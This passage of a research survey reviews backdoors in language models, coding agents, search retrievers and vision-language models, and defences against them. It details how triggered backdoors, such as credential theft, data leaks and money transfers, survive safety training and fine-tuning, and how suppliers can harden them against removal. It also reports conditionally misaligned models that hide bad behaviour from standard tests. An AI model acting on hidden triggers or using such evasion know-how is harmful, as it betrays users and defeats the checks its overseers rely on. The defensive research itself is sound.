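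Three of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks still had a measurable effect after safety training. The strongest was a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, which worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. It also persisted when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. The exception was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers think the models were trained on too few poisoned conversations to learn it properly, in which case safety training had little to remove.

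Longer clean training can weaken such backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that switches a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success started near 100% and fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Mixing clean data in with the poisoned data helped less. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on clean and poisoned examples together, attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

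A conditional behaviour can also survive safety training when nobody chose a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes such models behave badly on many unrelated questions, such as by giving dangerous medical advice. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest conversations. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code.

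In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a single round of training. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers 22.3% of the time when prompted in the coding format, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without that format, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even in mixtures with far more insecure code. These behaviours are less reliable than a planted backdoor, and the benign data reduced them. But a client would face them even with an honest supplier, and its usual tests would miss them for the same reason they miss a backdoor.

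## Clean fine-tuning of coding agents, search retrievers and vision-language models

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually trains it further on the product's own tasks, and may hope that this also removes any backdoor. In the autumn of 2026, three groups measured how this training affects backdoors in agents that repair software, search systems, and models that answer questions about images. It removed most of the backdoor in the coding agents. In the other two systems, it mostly failed to remove the backdoor, or seriously damaged the model.

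### Coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tracked their credential-stealing backdoor through two stages of training that developers commonly use to turn a language model into an agent. Supervised fine-tuning used records of successful bug repairs. Each record contains the bug report, the agent's commands and their output, but the loss counts only the text the agent wrote. The developer made 3,000 updates with eight records each, almost five passes through 5,000 records. None of the records came from a task the supplier had used to plant the backdoor.

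Reinforcement learning then ran for 150 steps, with the model making four attempts at each bug-fixing task. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it fixed the bug, a partial reward if it failed but resembled the correct fix, and 0 if it produced no fix.

The table shows attack success rates in percent, measured on 100 test contexts per column. The trigger appeared either at a random point in the agent's work or at the first possible point.

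| Model | Random point: as supplied | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | First point: after supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

Supervised training removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed the rest. The rise from 6% to 12% is a difference of six contexts and could be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, however, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning, which is less likely to be chance. Zhan and colleagues do not know what causes such increases.

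More supervised training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate substantially only when the data were new. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered it from 20% to 17%, and 800 more left it at 16%. Switching instead to 4,871 unused records lowered it from 17% to 2% after 3,100 updates. The new records also differed in showing failed repairs, so novelty alone may not explain the drop. The researchers did not establish that the model still performed its task well.

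A supplier can also prepare a backdoor to survive this training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this preparation raised the final attack success rate from 20% to 76%. Planting the backdoor in the largest model cut the share of benchmark bugs it could fix from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a client who knew the original model would probably have noticed.

### Why a reward for solving tasks has little effect

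The reinforcement learning method here, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so training makes the actions in the first attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely, in proportion to each attempt's distance from the average. As in safety training, the rewards do not reflect triggered behaviour, because an agent that never meets the trigger never uploads the credentials and so never loses reward for it.

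Even tasks that contained the trigger might not help, because the reward depends only on fixing the bug. An agent could upload the file, fix the bug and still earn the full reward.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a customer-service agent that leaked user data when a trigger appeared. The agent was trained on 200 clean tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. After three passes, it completed 45.3% of its test tasks, up from 35.4%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that a short phase of reinforcement learning restored a coding agent's ordinary performance but barely changed attack success.

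The missing trigger cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhan and colleagues' supervised records also lacked it. Their reinforcement learning also used a learning rate a hundred times lower and a twentieth as many updates, so it could change the weights much less.

Larger update steps do not necessarily remove the backdoor, though. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using clean data. Their learning rate during reinforcement learning was still half that of the supervised stage. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if any run produced the malicious command. In their 4-billion-parameter model, with a type of file path as the trigger, the attack success rate was 92.0% after supervised training, 91.3% after preference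 training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

That experiment cannot show how much of the backdoor the supervised stage erased, because that stage taught the model the format of the agent's conversations, which made the backdoor usable. Before the model learned this format, the rate was only 30.2%.

### Search retrievers

A retriever picks the passages that a search agent reads. It turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers and returns the passages whose lists best match the question's. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied retrievers that return useless passages when the question contains the word "author". They scored the agent's answers from 0 to 100 by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

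The defence was to fine-tune the retriever on 27,500 clean pairs of questions and passages, for 5 to 30 passes. A second version first set the smallest 30% of the weights in the retriever's linear layers to zero and kept them there. The table shows answer quality on two sets of questions, without and with the trigger. If the backdoor is removed, the scores without and with the trigger should be close.

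| Defence | HotpotQA: clean / triggered | Gap | TriviaQA: clean / triggered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 / 25.6 | 28.4 | 72.4 / 46.7 | 25.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.5 / 25.5 | 30.1 | 70.6 / 47.5 | 23.1 |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2 / 25.5 | 28.6 | 71.7 / 47.6 | 24.1 |

These are the most favourable results, because Xu and colleagues report each defence at the training length that gave the best triggered score, and a client cannot measure that score. Longer training did not consistently improve the results, and planting a second backdoor and then unlearning it also failed.

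The failure is more surprising because the trigger is an ordinary word. About 0.8% of TriviaQA questions contain "author". If the clean pairs were similar and unfiltered, roughly 220 of them would have shown the trigger with the right passage. These would be direct counterexamples to the backdoor, which the clean data in the toy model never include.

### Vision-language models

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* tests LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, two models that write captions or answer questions about images. In both, an adapter converts the output of an image network into input for a language model. The supplier plants the backdoor by fine-tuning the adapter on 3,000 examples, after which an image containing the trigger makes the model produce a fixed phrase. The client then fine-tunes the adapter for two passes through 1,000 clean examples.

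The table gives attack success rates, in percent, after this fine-tuning. Nearly all were above 90% before it. The last column gives Qwen3-VL's score on ordinary questions before and after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Attack | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, questions | Qwen's score on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.4 | 99.2 | 59.0 | 7.2 | 84.2 → 58.0 |
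| Blended | 93.2 | 98.1 | 19.3 | 0.2 | 83.6 → 8.7 |
| WaNet | 96.3 | 87.5 | 4.9 | 0 | 84.9 → 36.7 |
| ISSBA, a hidden pattern that differs for each image | 83.6 | 94.3 | 36.9 | 0 | 83.1 → 65.0 |
| TrojVLM, a patch | 96.1 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 0 | 83.7 → 37.3 |
| VLOOD, a patch | 28.3 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 85.3 → 85.7 |

On LLaVA captions, five of the six backdoors still worked more than 83% of the time after fine-tuning. On Qwen questions, fine-tuning stopped five of the six backdoors but ruined those models' answers, while the sixth model still answered well but kept its backdoor. On Qwen captions, however, fine-tuning reduced WaNet's success rate to 4.9% without lowering caption quality.

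### OrthoPurify

The same researchers propose OrthoPurify, which uses fine-tuning to locate the backdoor and a separate calculation to remove it. The client needs the public weights from which the supplier started. W denotes the supplied weights of one layer, and ΔW denotes their difference from the public weights. ΔW describes how the supplier's training changed the layer's response to its inputs. For each layer in the adapter, the client proceeds as follows.

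1. Fine-tune a copy of the public weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and record how the layer changes.
2. Find the ten input directions in which the supplier's training changed the layer's response most, and the ten for the client's own short training.
3. Compare the two sets by their principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions that can be built from the two sets. The next is the angle between the closest pair at right angles to the first pair, and so on.
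4. Collect the supplier's directions whose angle exceeds 50° as the columns of a matrix D, and replace W with W − ΔW D Dᵀ.

The last step undoes the supplier's changes in the suspicious directions and keeps the rest.

Suppose the public version of the loan model ignores the field t, and the supplier's training changed how a layer responds to income and to t. The client's short training changes the response to income and, slightly, to debt. Both sets of changes include the income direction, so the angle there is 0°. The supplier's other direction, t, is at 90° to every direction the client's training changed, so OrthoPurify resets the response to t. OrthoPurify can single out t because clean data give it no gradient, which is also why FT-SAM and TSBD fail in the toy model.

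OrthoPurify also risks erasing what the layer had learned from the supplier's honest training. In this example, that would happen if the honest training had taught the layer to use a field that the client's short training left alone.

In the researchers' comparisons with fully trained clean models, most angles were below 30° and a few were above 70°. Two training steps were enough to find nearly the same suspicious directions as a fully trained clean model. The researchers explain that further steps make the update larger but barely change its main directions.

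OrthoPurify reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. In one timed test it took 46 seconds, compared with 25 minutes for clean fine-tuning. The models mostly kept their ordinary performance, but LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4 after OrthoPurify removed the VLOOD backdoor. On four models without a backdoor, it raised the scores of three and lowered the fourth's from 71.0 to 66.9.

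A control experiment supports the explanation, showing that the choice of directions matters more than their number. When the researchers removed the same number of the ten directions at random, average attack success was still between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack.

A supplier who knows how OrthoPurify works can bring the backdoor's directions closer to the clean ones. In tests with BadNets on LLaVA, such backdoors still worked more than 91% of the time at the 50° threshold. Lowering the threshold to 20° cut their success rate to 0% but also reduced caption scores by up to about 9 points. A client without the trigger can still lower the threshold until clean performance suffers. In another test, with the backdoor in the image network instead of the adapter, OrthoPurify reduced its success rate from 96.9% to 6.8%.

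The method depends on clean starting weights. The bank's supplier trained the loan model from scratch, so the bank has no such weights to compare it with. In Hu and colleagues' models, the backdoor is already in the pre-trained weights, so subtracting those weights would hide the backdoor. A client with public weights and plenty of clean data could also train its own adapter instead of using the supplier's.

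### Why the coding agents forgot more

The amount of training does not explain the difference. With 30 passes over its data, the retriever received about 3,200 updates, roughly as many as the coding agents, and was trained on over 30 times as many examples as they were. The vision-language models had far less training, which might explain LLaVA's result, but the same training changed Qwen3-VL drastically.

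The differences in learning rate don't match the differences in results either. The vision-language adapters had the highest rate, 0.0002, compared with 0.00005 for the coding agents and 0.00002 for the retriever. But rates are hard to compare across such different networks, and Xu and colleagues don't report testing a higher rate.

Whether a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning depends on more than the form of its trigger. The same BadNets patch worked 99.2% of the time on LLaVA and 7.2% on Qwen3-VL after the same fine-tuning on the same task. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the effect of clean fine-tuning varied unpredictably with the combination of network and data. On photographs of house numbers, it cut the backdoor's success rate to 3.1% in a ResNet-18, but only from 75.5% to 71.1% in a simpler convolutional network. On traffic signs, the rate fell from 75.0% to 4.9%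 in the simpler network, but only to 21.9% in the ResNet-18.

A more promising explanation is how the backdoor shares weights with the main task. In the coding agents, the gradient on clean data pointed partly against the backdoor. In LLaVA, the backdoor depended on directions almost orthogonal to those of clean training, and fine-tuning left at least 93% of the squared norm of the supplier's update along them. Nobody has published a similar measurement for the retriever.

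Fine-tuning may also have been less effective because the clean data was too similar to data the model had already trained on. When Zhan and colleagues kept the developer's tasks separate from the supplier's, 20% and 8% of attacks survived supervised training in the two smaller models. In their earlier version, where the tasks could overlap, 40% and 49% survived. Xu and colleagues used 27,500 clean examples to plant the backdoor and 27,500 to remove it. If these were the same examples, the retriever already fitted them, so fine-tuning would probably have changed it little. In one of Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the client fine-tuned a web-browsing agent on the supplier's data with the poisoned examples removed, and the backdoor still worked every time.

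Their customer-service agent is a counterexample, because its clean data came from other kinds of tasks and attack success stayed above 90%. None of these studies varied familiarity alone, so it remains a plausible but untested cause.

### What 7% means over many tries

An attack success rate of 7% looks like a good result for the client, but an attacker may be able to place the trigger in many files and needs only one success. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

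1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.07 and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. The 7% estimate comes from only 100 contexts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%, which would make the result anywhere from about 80% to more than 99%.

The attempts may not be independent. Zhan and colleagues tested each context once, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. Under that setting, repeating a context should give the same result, so 50 attempts in one of the 93 contexts that failed would all fail. The 97% figure applies to an attacker who reaches 50 unrelated contexts.

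Hu and colleagues sampled varied answers from their model, but the attack's successes still clustered in certain prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, 1.8% of single tries succeeded. If tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 44%, but the measured rate was 10.5%. With the file path as the trigger, 50.9% of single tries succeeded. Independent tries at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 32, yet 7.3% of prompts never produced the command. An attacker therefore gains more from trying new contexts than from repeating an old one.

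The client needs an attack success rate of about 0.1% or less to keep the chance of any success in 50 independent tries below 5%. A test on 100 contexts cannot establish that, because even if none of them triggers the backdoor, as with the smallest coding agent when the trigger came first, the true rate could still be about 3%. OrthoPurify's 0% is stronger evidence because it comes from 512 images per setting, but the true rate could still be about 0.6%, which gives roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one success in 50 tries.

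## Planting a known backdoor and unlearning it

A client that knows the trigger can easily remove a backdoor by fine-tuning on triggered examples with correct answers, as in exact purification. Li, Chen and colleagues did this to language models in *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025), reducing attack success from nearly 100% to 0.02% or less. A client that does not know the trigger can plant a second backdoor with its own trigger and then train the network to unlearn it, hoping that the supplier's backdoor will disappear too.

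1. Planting: the client chooses a trigger and a response, and fine-tunes the supplied model until the trigger reliably sets off the response.
2. Unlearning: the client fine-tunes the model on inputs that contain this trigger, paired with normal answers, until the trigger has no effect.

This can only work if the two backdoors share some of the model's machinery. Suppose the bank's loan model computes

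score = w·x + u·(v·t + c·b),

where t is the supplier's trigger, b is the bank's own trigger, and u is a weight through which both act. Clean applications have t = b = 0, so they give u no gradient. Applications with b = 1 do, even though the supplier's trigger is absent from them.

Let u = 1 and v = c = 10 after planting, so that either trigger gets a loan for the applicant with w·x = −4. If unlearning lowers u to 0.2, both triggers add only 2 to the score and both fail. If it lowers c to 2 instead, the bank's trigger again adds only 2 and fails, but the supplier's still adds 10 and works. The bank sees the same result for its own trigger in both cases.

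### Evidence for shared machinery

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked for such sharing in chat models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. They ran 50 prompts with and without a trigger and averaged the difference in activations to find the direction in which the trigger moves them at each layer. They compared the directions for pairs of triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

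In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two inserted strings, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as an inserted string and a Shakespearean style. Similar answers alone do not seem to explain the similarity. Iwahana and colleagues also made the model comply by adding an optimised string that was not a backdoor trigger. On 16 prompts where all three methods produced nearly the same answer, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the optimised string. However, both backdoors in these models came from a single training run, whereas a client plants its own backdoor later.

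The removal experiments included a client that receives a finished model. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for the unknown trigger in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The middle column shows results after fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, without any trigger.

| Unknown trigger | As supplied | Fine-tuning on refusals | Planting and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
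| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

After the procedure, attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time in a Qwen and a Mistral model. The Mistral models' helpfulness scores fell from 4.6 to about 4.1 out of 10, while the other models' scores changed little. Planting and unlearning also involves more training than fine-tuning on refusals, which may explain part of its advantage.

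The client in these experiments knew what the unknown backdoor did and planted one with the same purpose. When Iwahana and colleagues instead planted a backdoor that made the model begin each answer with an insult, unlearning it barely weakened a backdoor for harmful requests. They suggest planting several backdoors with different purposes, but did not test this.

### 115 experiments on tool-using agents

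In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure on Qwen3-8B agents that handle files, email and bank accounts in a simulated environment. The triggers were the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal style. The harmful actions included deleting files, sending data to outsiders and transferring money. In each experiment, the client's backdoor differed from the supplier's in both trigger and action.

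The training examples taught the agent to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before it acted. This let Huang and colleagues measure separately whether the agent recognised a trigger and whether it carried out the action.

The client's backdoor failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments. The table shows the state of the supplier's backdoor in the other 100, after the client planted its own backdoor and before any unlearning.

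| Outcome | Experiments | Response to the supplier's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Supplier's action below 5%, trigger mostly unrecognised |
| Rerouted | 19 | Trigger recognised at least half the time, supplier's action at most 5% |
| Weakened | 10 | Between the other outcomes |
| Intact | 15 | Supplier's action at least 50% |

Planting the known backdoor, without unlearning it, almost stopped the supplier's action in 75 of 100 experiments, although the training never targeted that action. It was hard to predict which of the supplier's backdoors would survive. Neither the kind of action nor the choice between training all the weights and training a small adapter determined whether a backdoor survived.

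However, whether a supplier's backdoor survived depended on the examples used to train it. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that still worked 54% to 77% of the time after the client's backdoor was planted, and made new versions using examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting the client's backdoor erased four of the five. A client never sees the supplier's examples, so it cannot tell whether its model has a backdoor that planting would erase.

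Huang and colleagues report 40 unlearning runs. In 22, they trained the agent to complete the user's task as if the client's trigger were absent. The supplier's backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of those runs. In the other 18, they trained the agent to mention the trigger, decline the harmful action and continue with the task, and the success rate of the supplier's backdoor fell below 5% in 14. They conclude that unlearning removes almost all the backdoors that survive planting. But planting had left the supplier's backdoor intact in relatively few of the 40 runs, so unlearning's success rate against the most persistent backdoors is less certain.

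### Rerouting

One of the supplier's backdoors made the agent email an outsider when the user was in Miaoli, a city in Taiwan. The client then planted a backdoor that made the agent delete a file when the user was in Montebello. Afterwards, the agent still recognised Miaoli as a trigger but no longer sent the email. When rerouting is complete, Miaoli triggers the file deletion instead.

The client's action occurred at least half the time in 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. Six of these were among the ten pairs in which both triggers had the same type, such as two locations or two languages. Some backdoors that Huang and colleagues counted as erased had also been rerouted, since the agent no longer wrote the phrase but still carried out the client's action. A client should therefore plant a harmless response, in case unlearning fails.

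Planting a known backdoor never left the supplier's backdoor intact when the two triggers were of the same type. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a phrase that the triggers shared. Every location trigger made the agent write "Magic location detected!", so training the agent to follow that phrase with a new action changed what it did for every location. A real client would not know what phrase the supplier had used, if any, so this result may be too favourable. The client would also have to guess the type of trigger.

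*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had already used a similar effect to defend chat models. The defence plants two triggers that both produce a neutral phrase, with a penalty that pulls their last-layer activations together. The supplier's trigger then tends to produce the neutral phrase too. Training the model to answer normally when the planted triggers are present also makes it answer normally to the supplier's trigger.

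Planting a known backdoor and unlearning it reduced average attack success across three models from at least 95% to between 2.9% and 5.9%, while fine-tuning on clean data left it between 41% and 90%. Lin and colleagues also disabled attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer, one at a time in the layers most important to the backdoor. In a Qwen model, this cut the supplier's attack success by an average of 40% before the known backdoors were planted and 94% afterwards. After planting, the supplier's backdoor apparently depended on a few components that the planted backdoors also used.

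For eight pairs of backdoors in agents, Huang and colleagues compared the 1,000 weights that changed most when each backdoor was planted, and at most 0.4% were the same. The neurons whose activations changed most overlapped much more, by 23% to 79%. But the average neuron overlap was about the same for backdoors that planting another backdoor erased (52%) as for those that survived (48%), so shared neurons alone do not determine whether a backdoor survives.

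### Several backdoors in one model

A supplier can plant more than one backdoor. When Huang and colleagues started with two to four in the same agent, planting the client's backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Most of the additional surviving backdoors were rerouted or weakened. Unlearning the client's backdoor then reduced attack success below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

They also tested the case where the client already knows one of the supplier's triggers and unlearns it directly. This cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors, including all 18 in the agents with three backdoors. Unlearning the internet-address trigger helped least. In one agent, a backdoor that transferred money when the user wrote in French still worked every time.

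### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

Huang and colleagues trained agents to mention the client's trigger but decline the action, and three agents recognised the trigger every time while almost never acting on it. This shows that an agent can recognise a trigger without acting on it, though these agents were explicitly trained to do so.

They also examined one agent whose supplier had planted a backdoor that made it transfer money in response to certain internet addresses. They estimated which output words each layer's activations promoted. After the client had planted and unlearned a backdoor triggered by formal language, the agent responded normally to the supplier's trigger, and the last layers promoted words from the normal answer. Words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted in intermediate layers. But such words had also been prominent for harmless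 addresses before the repair, so they may not show that the agent still detected the supplier's trigger.

If recognition of the trigger survives, the backdoor is suppressed rather than erased. In the toy model, lowering u leaves v at 10, and any later training that raises u to 1 makes the supplier's trigger fully effective again. Huang and colleagues did not test how quickly their repaired agents would relearn the backdoor.

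### Which removals carry over

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied unlearning separately from planting. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, each with eight backdoors. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Nearly all the triggers were sequences of three unusual words.

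The researchers unlearned one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on web text. In 1% of the passages, they inserted the trigger and left the continuation unchanged. They trained a control model on the same kind of text without triggers.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the two case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Unlearning the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected the French one. The control model kept its backdoors, so further training on clean text does not explain the suppression.

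Unlearning other backdoors rarely weakened the two that produced fixed sentences, but unlearning a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism. A client that plants and unlearns a language-switching backdoor could therefore fail to remove a supplier's fixed-sentence backdoor.

The Gaperon models are closest to the client's situation, because their developers planted the French and German backdoors during pre-training and the researchers added the other six later. In the larger Gaperon model, unlearning the lower-case backdoor, one of the six added later, weakened both of the older ones. Backdoors planted at different stages can therefore share internal mechanisms, though this effect was strongest between French and German, which were planted at the same stage.

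To explain the differences, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each unlearning run moved the activations in every part of the model when a given trigger was present. Write d_i(ℓ) for the average movement in part ℓ when the client unlearns backdoor i. For two unlearning runs i and j, the distance is

sum over ℓ of |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|.

Here j is the run that directly unlearns the backdoor whose trigger is present. Unlearning a different backdoor usually suppressed this one too when it produced a similar pattern of movement. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success, where 1 means the two always rise together, was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

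The correlation does not establish the cause, because a model produces ordinary text once a trigger stops working, and that alone may make its activations resemble those after direct unlearning. The formula also compares only how far activations move, not in which direction. A client cannot use it to check a repair, because it requires the supplier's trigger.

Transfer may have been easier because the triggers had a similar form, since a model could learn to ignore any three odd words in a row. In a small test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. More triggered passages and higher learning rates both increased transfer, so a client can strengthen the effect without knowing the supplier's trigger.

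### A retriever that unlearned only the client's backdoor

Backdoors remained in search retrievers after this procedure, as they had after clean fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues adapted a defence for image classifiers in two versions. One planted a trigger that made the retriever return the same passage for every question, and the other matched each triggered question with a passage meant for a different question. Planting took five passes through 27,500 clean pairs, and unlearning took two, five or ten passes.

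In the single-passage version, the client's planted passage won in all 512 training pairs checked after planting and in none after unlearning, so both stages had worked as intended. But the supplier's trigger still made the agent's answers much worse. On HotpotQA, answer quality with that trigger was 28.1 out of 100 before the defence and 26.0 afterwards, compared with 56.0 for questions without the trigger. The other version scored 27.5 with the trigger and 53.6 without it. Longer unlearning did not consistently help.

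Here, c falls but u does not. A difference in purpose between the two backdoors probably does not explain why the single-passage version failed. The scores before the defence match those that Xu and colleagues report for a supplier's backdoor that always promoted one fixed passage, much like the client's. Unlearning a planted backdoor therefore does not guarantee that the supplier's is removed, even when the two have similar purposes. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a version designed for retrievers would work better.

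### Learning a stand-in for the trigger

SANDE, a method by Li, Chen and colleagues, searches for an input that triggers the supplier's backdoor instead of planting a new backdoor. The client needs to know the harmful response r, or at least how it begins. SANDE places a short sequence of adjustable vectors p before each prompt x, and the model reads them as if they were tokens. Training then has two steps.

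1. Keep the model fixed and adjust p to minimise −log P(r | p, x), so that p makes the model produce the harmful response.
2. Keep p fixed and adjust the model to minimise −log P(y | p, x), where y is the correct answer.

They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The trigger "Current year 2023" made the models begin their answers with "You are stupid". For each model, the table gives ranges over two training sets. It shows changes in scores on the MMLU knowledge test in percentage points.

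| Training | Attack success (%) | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 94.9 to 99.9 | −0.4 to +1.1 |
| Stand-in, only the first token of the response known | 0 to 0.13 | −4.5 to −2.1 |
| Stand-in, whole response known | 0 to 0.34 | −2.8 to −0.2 |
| Real trigger known | 0 to 0.02 | −0.9 to +0.6 |

The stand-in removed the backdoor almost as well as the real trigger, but reduced the models' knowledge more. Li and colleagues argue that a client can often notice part of a harmful response even when it cannot find the trigger. That may be true once the backdoor has been triggered in use, but a client that has just received the model has seen no such response and would have to guess one. A wrong guess could still seem to work, because adjustable vectors can make even a clean model produce many phrases. The client would then be training against an input unrelated to the backdoor.

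### What the client can check

A client can confirm that its own trigger has stopped working, but the retriever experiment shows that this is little evidence that the supplier's trigger has stopped working too. A stricter check is to plant two backdoors and unlearn only one. If the other survives, unlearning does not transfer reliably in this model. If it disappears, that is weaker evidence that the supplier's backdoor is also gone, because the client planted both of its own in the same way and at the same time, so they are probably more like each other than like the supplier's.

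The method is most credible when the client can guess what the backdoor does. The bank can make a reasonable guess, since a dishonest supplier would most likely sell loan approvals, and the bank can plant a trigger that also produces approvals. But it still has to guess the form of the trigger, and the successful experiments here all used language models, not loan-application classifiers.

Even a successful result in these experiments leaves some risk. Huang and colleagues count a backdoor as cleared when it works less than 5% of the time, which may still be too often if an attacker can try many times. They also tested most triggers on only 16 to 40 tasks.

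## Mathematical limits and guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, so testing a network on more tasks would not expose them. They also proved that a supplier can build a network that gradient descent never changes. Later work provides guarantees for the client, but only for data with a known mathematical structure.

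### Undetectable to whom

Goldwasser and colleagues compare two training procedures. The honest one produces a network h. The dishonest one produces a network h′ and a secret key, which lets the supplier turn any input into a nearby one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A accepts the two kinds of network almost equally often, so that

| Pr[A accepts h] − Pr[A accepts h′] |

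is negligible. Efficient means that the test's running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it by only sending inputs to the network and reading its outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even with access to the architecture and all the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses both definitions. The client here has the weights, so it may be able to find a backdoor that is only black-box undetectable.

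Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any network. They use digital signatures, which are created with a secret key and checked with a public key. An extra part of the network checks whether certain digits of the input are a valid signature of the rest and, if so, overrides the normal answer. Without the secret key, no efficient method can find a single input on which this network and the original differ, even with access to the weights. Inspecting the weights may still reveal that the network contains a signature checker.

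This backdoor undermines the argument for adversarial training, even if the client's set of input changes includes the trigger. The client has to find the worst-case change before training on it, and no efficient search will find it here.

White-box undetectable backdoors are harder to build, and the 2022 constructions cover only networks with one hidden layer. One such network computes

score(x) = sum over i of wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

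The gᵢ and bᵢ are drawn at random and then fixed, and training adjusts only the wᵢ. The supplier runs exactly this algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is almost exactly a half-integer, such as 1/2 or 7/2, for a secret vector k. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. So score(x + k) ≈ −score(x), and the decision flips. Anyone who could distinguish these gᵢ from honestly drawn ones could solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

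The sign reversal does not depend on the wᵢ, so a client that retrains only the last layer, or resets it and trains a new one, keeps the backdoor whatever clean data it uses.

The supplier's secret key gives less of an advantage than this suggests. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples in these cosine networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* extends white-box undetectability to a wider class of networks by scrambling their internal logic. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical, partly because networks without a backdoor would also have to contain scrambled circuits.

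### Robustness that no test can certify

Suppose a training procedure always produces a robust classifier, meaning one with no adversarial examples. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that procedure, a supplier can deliver a classifier for which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one.

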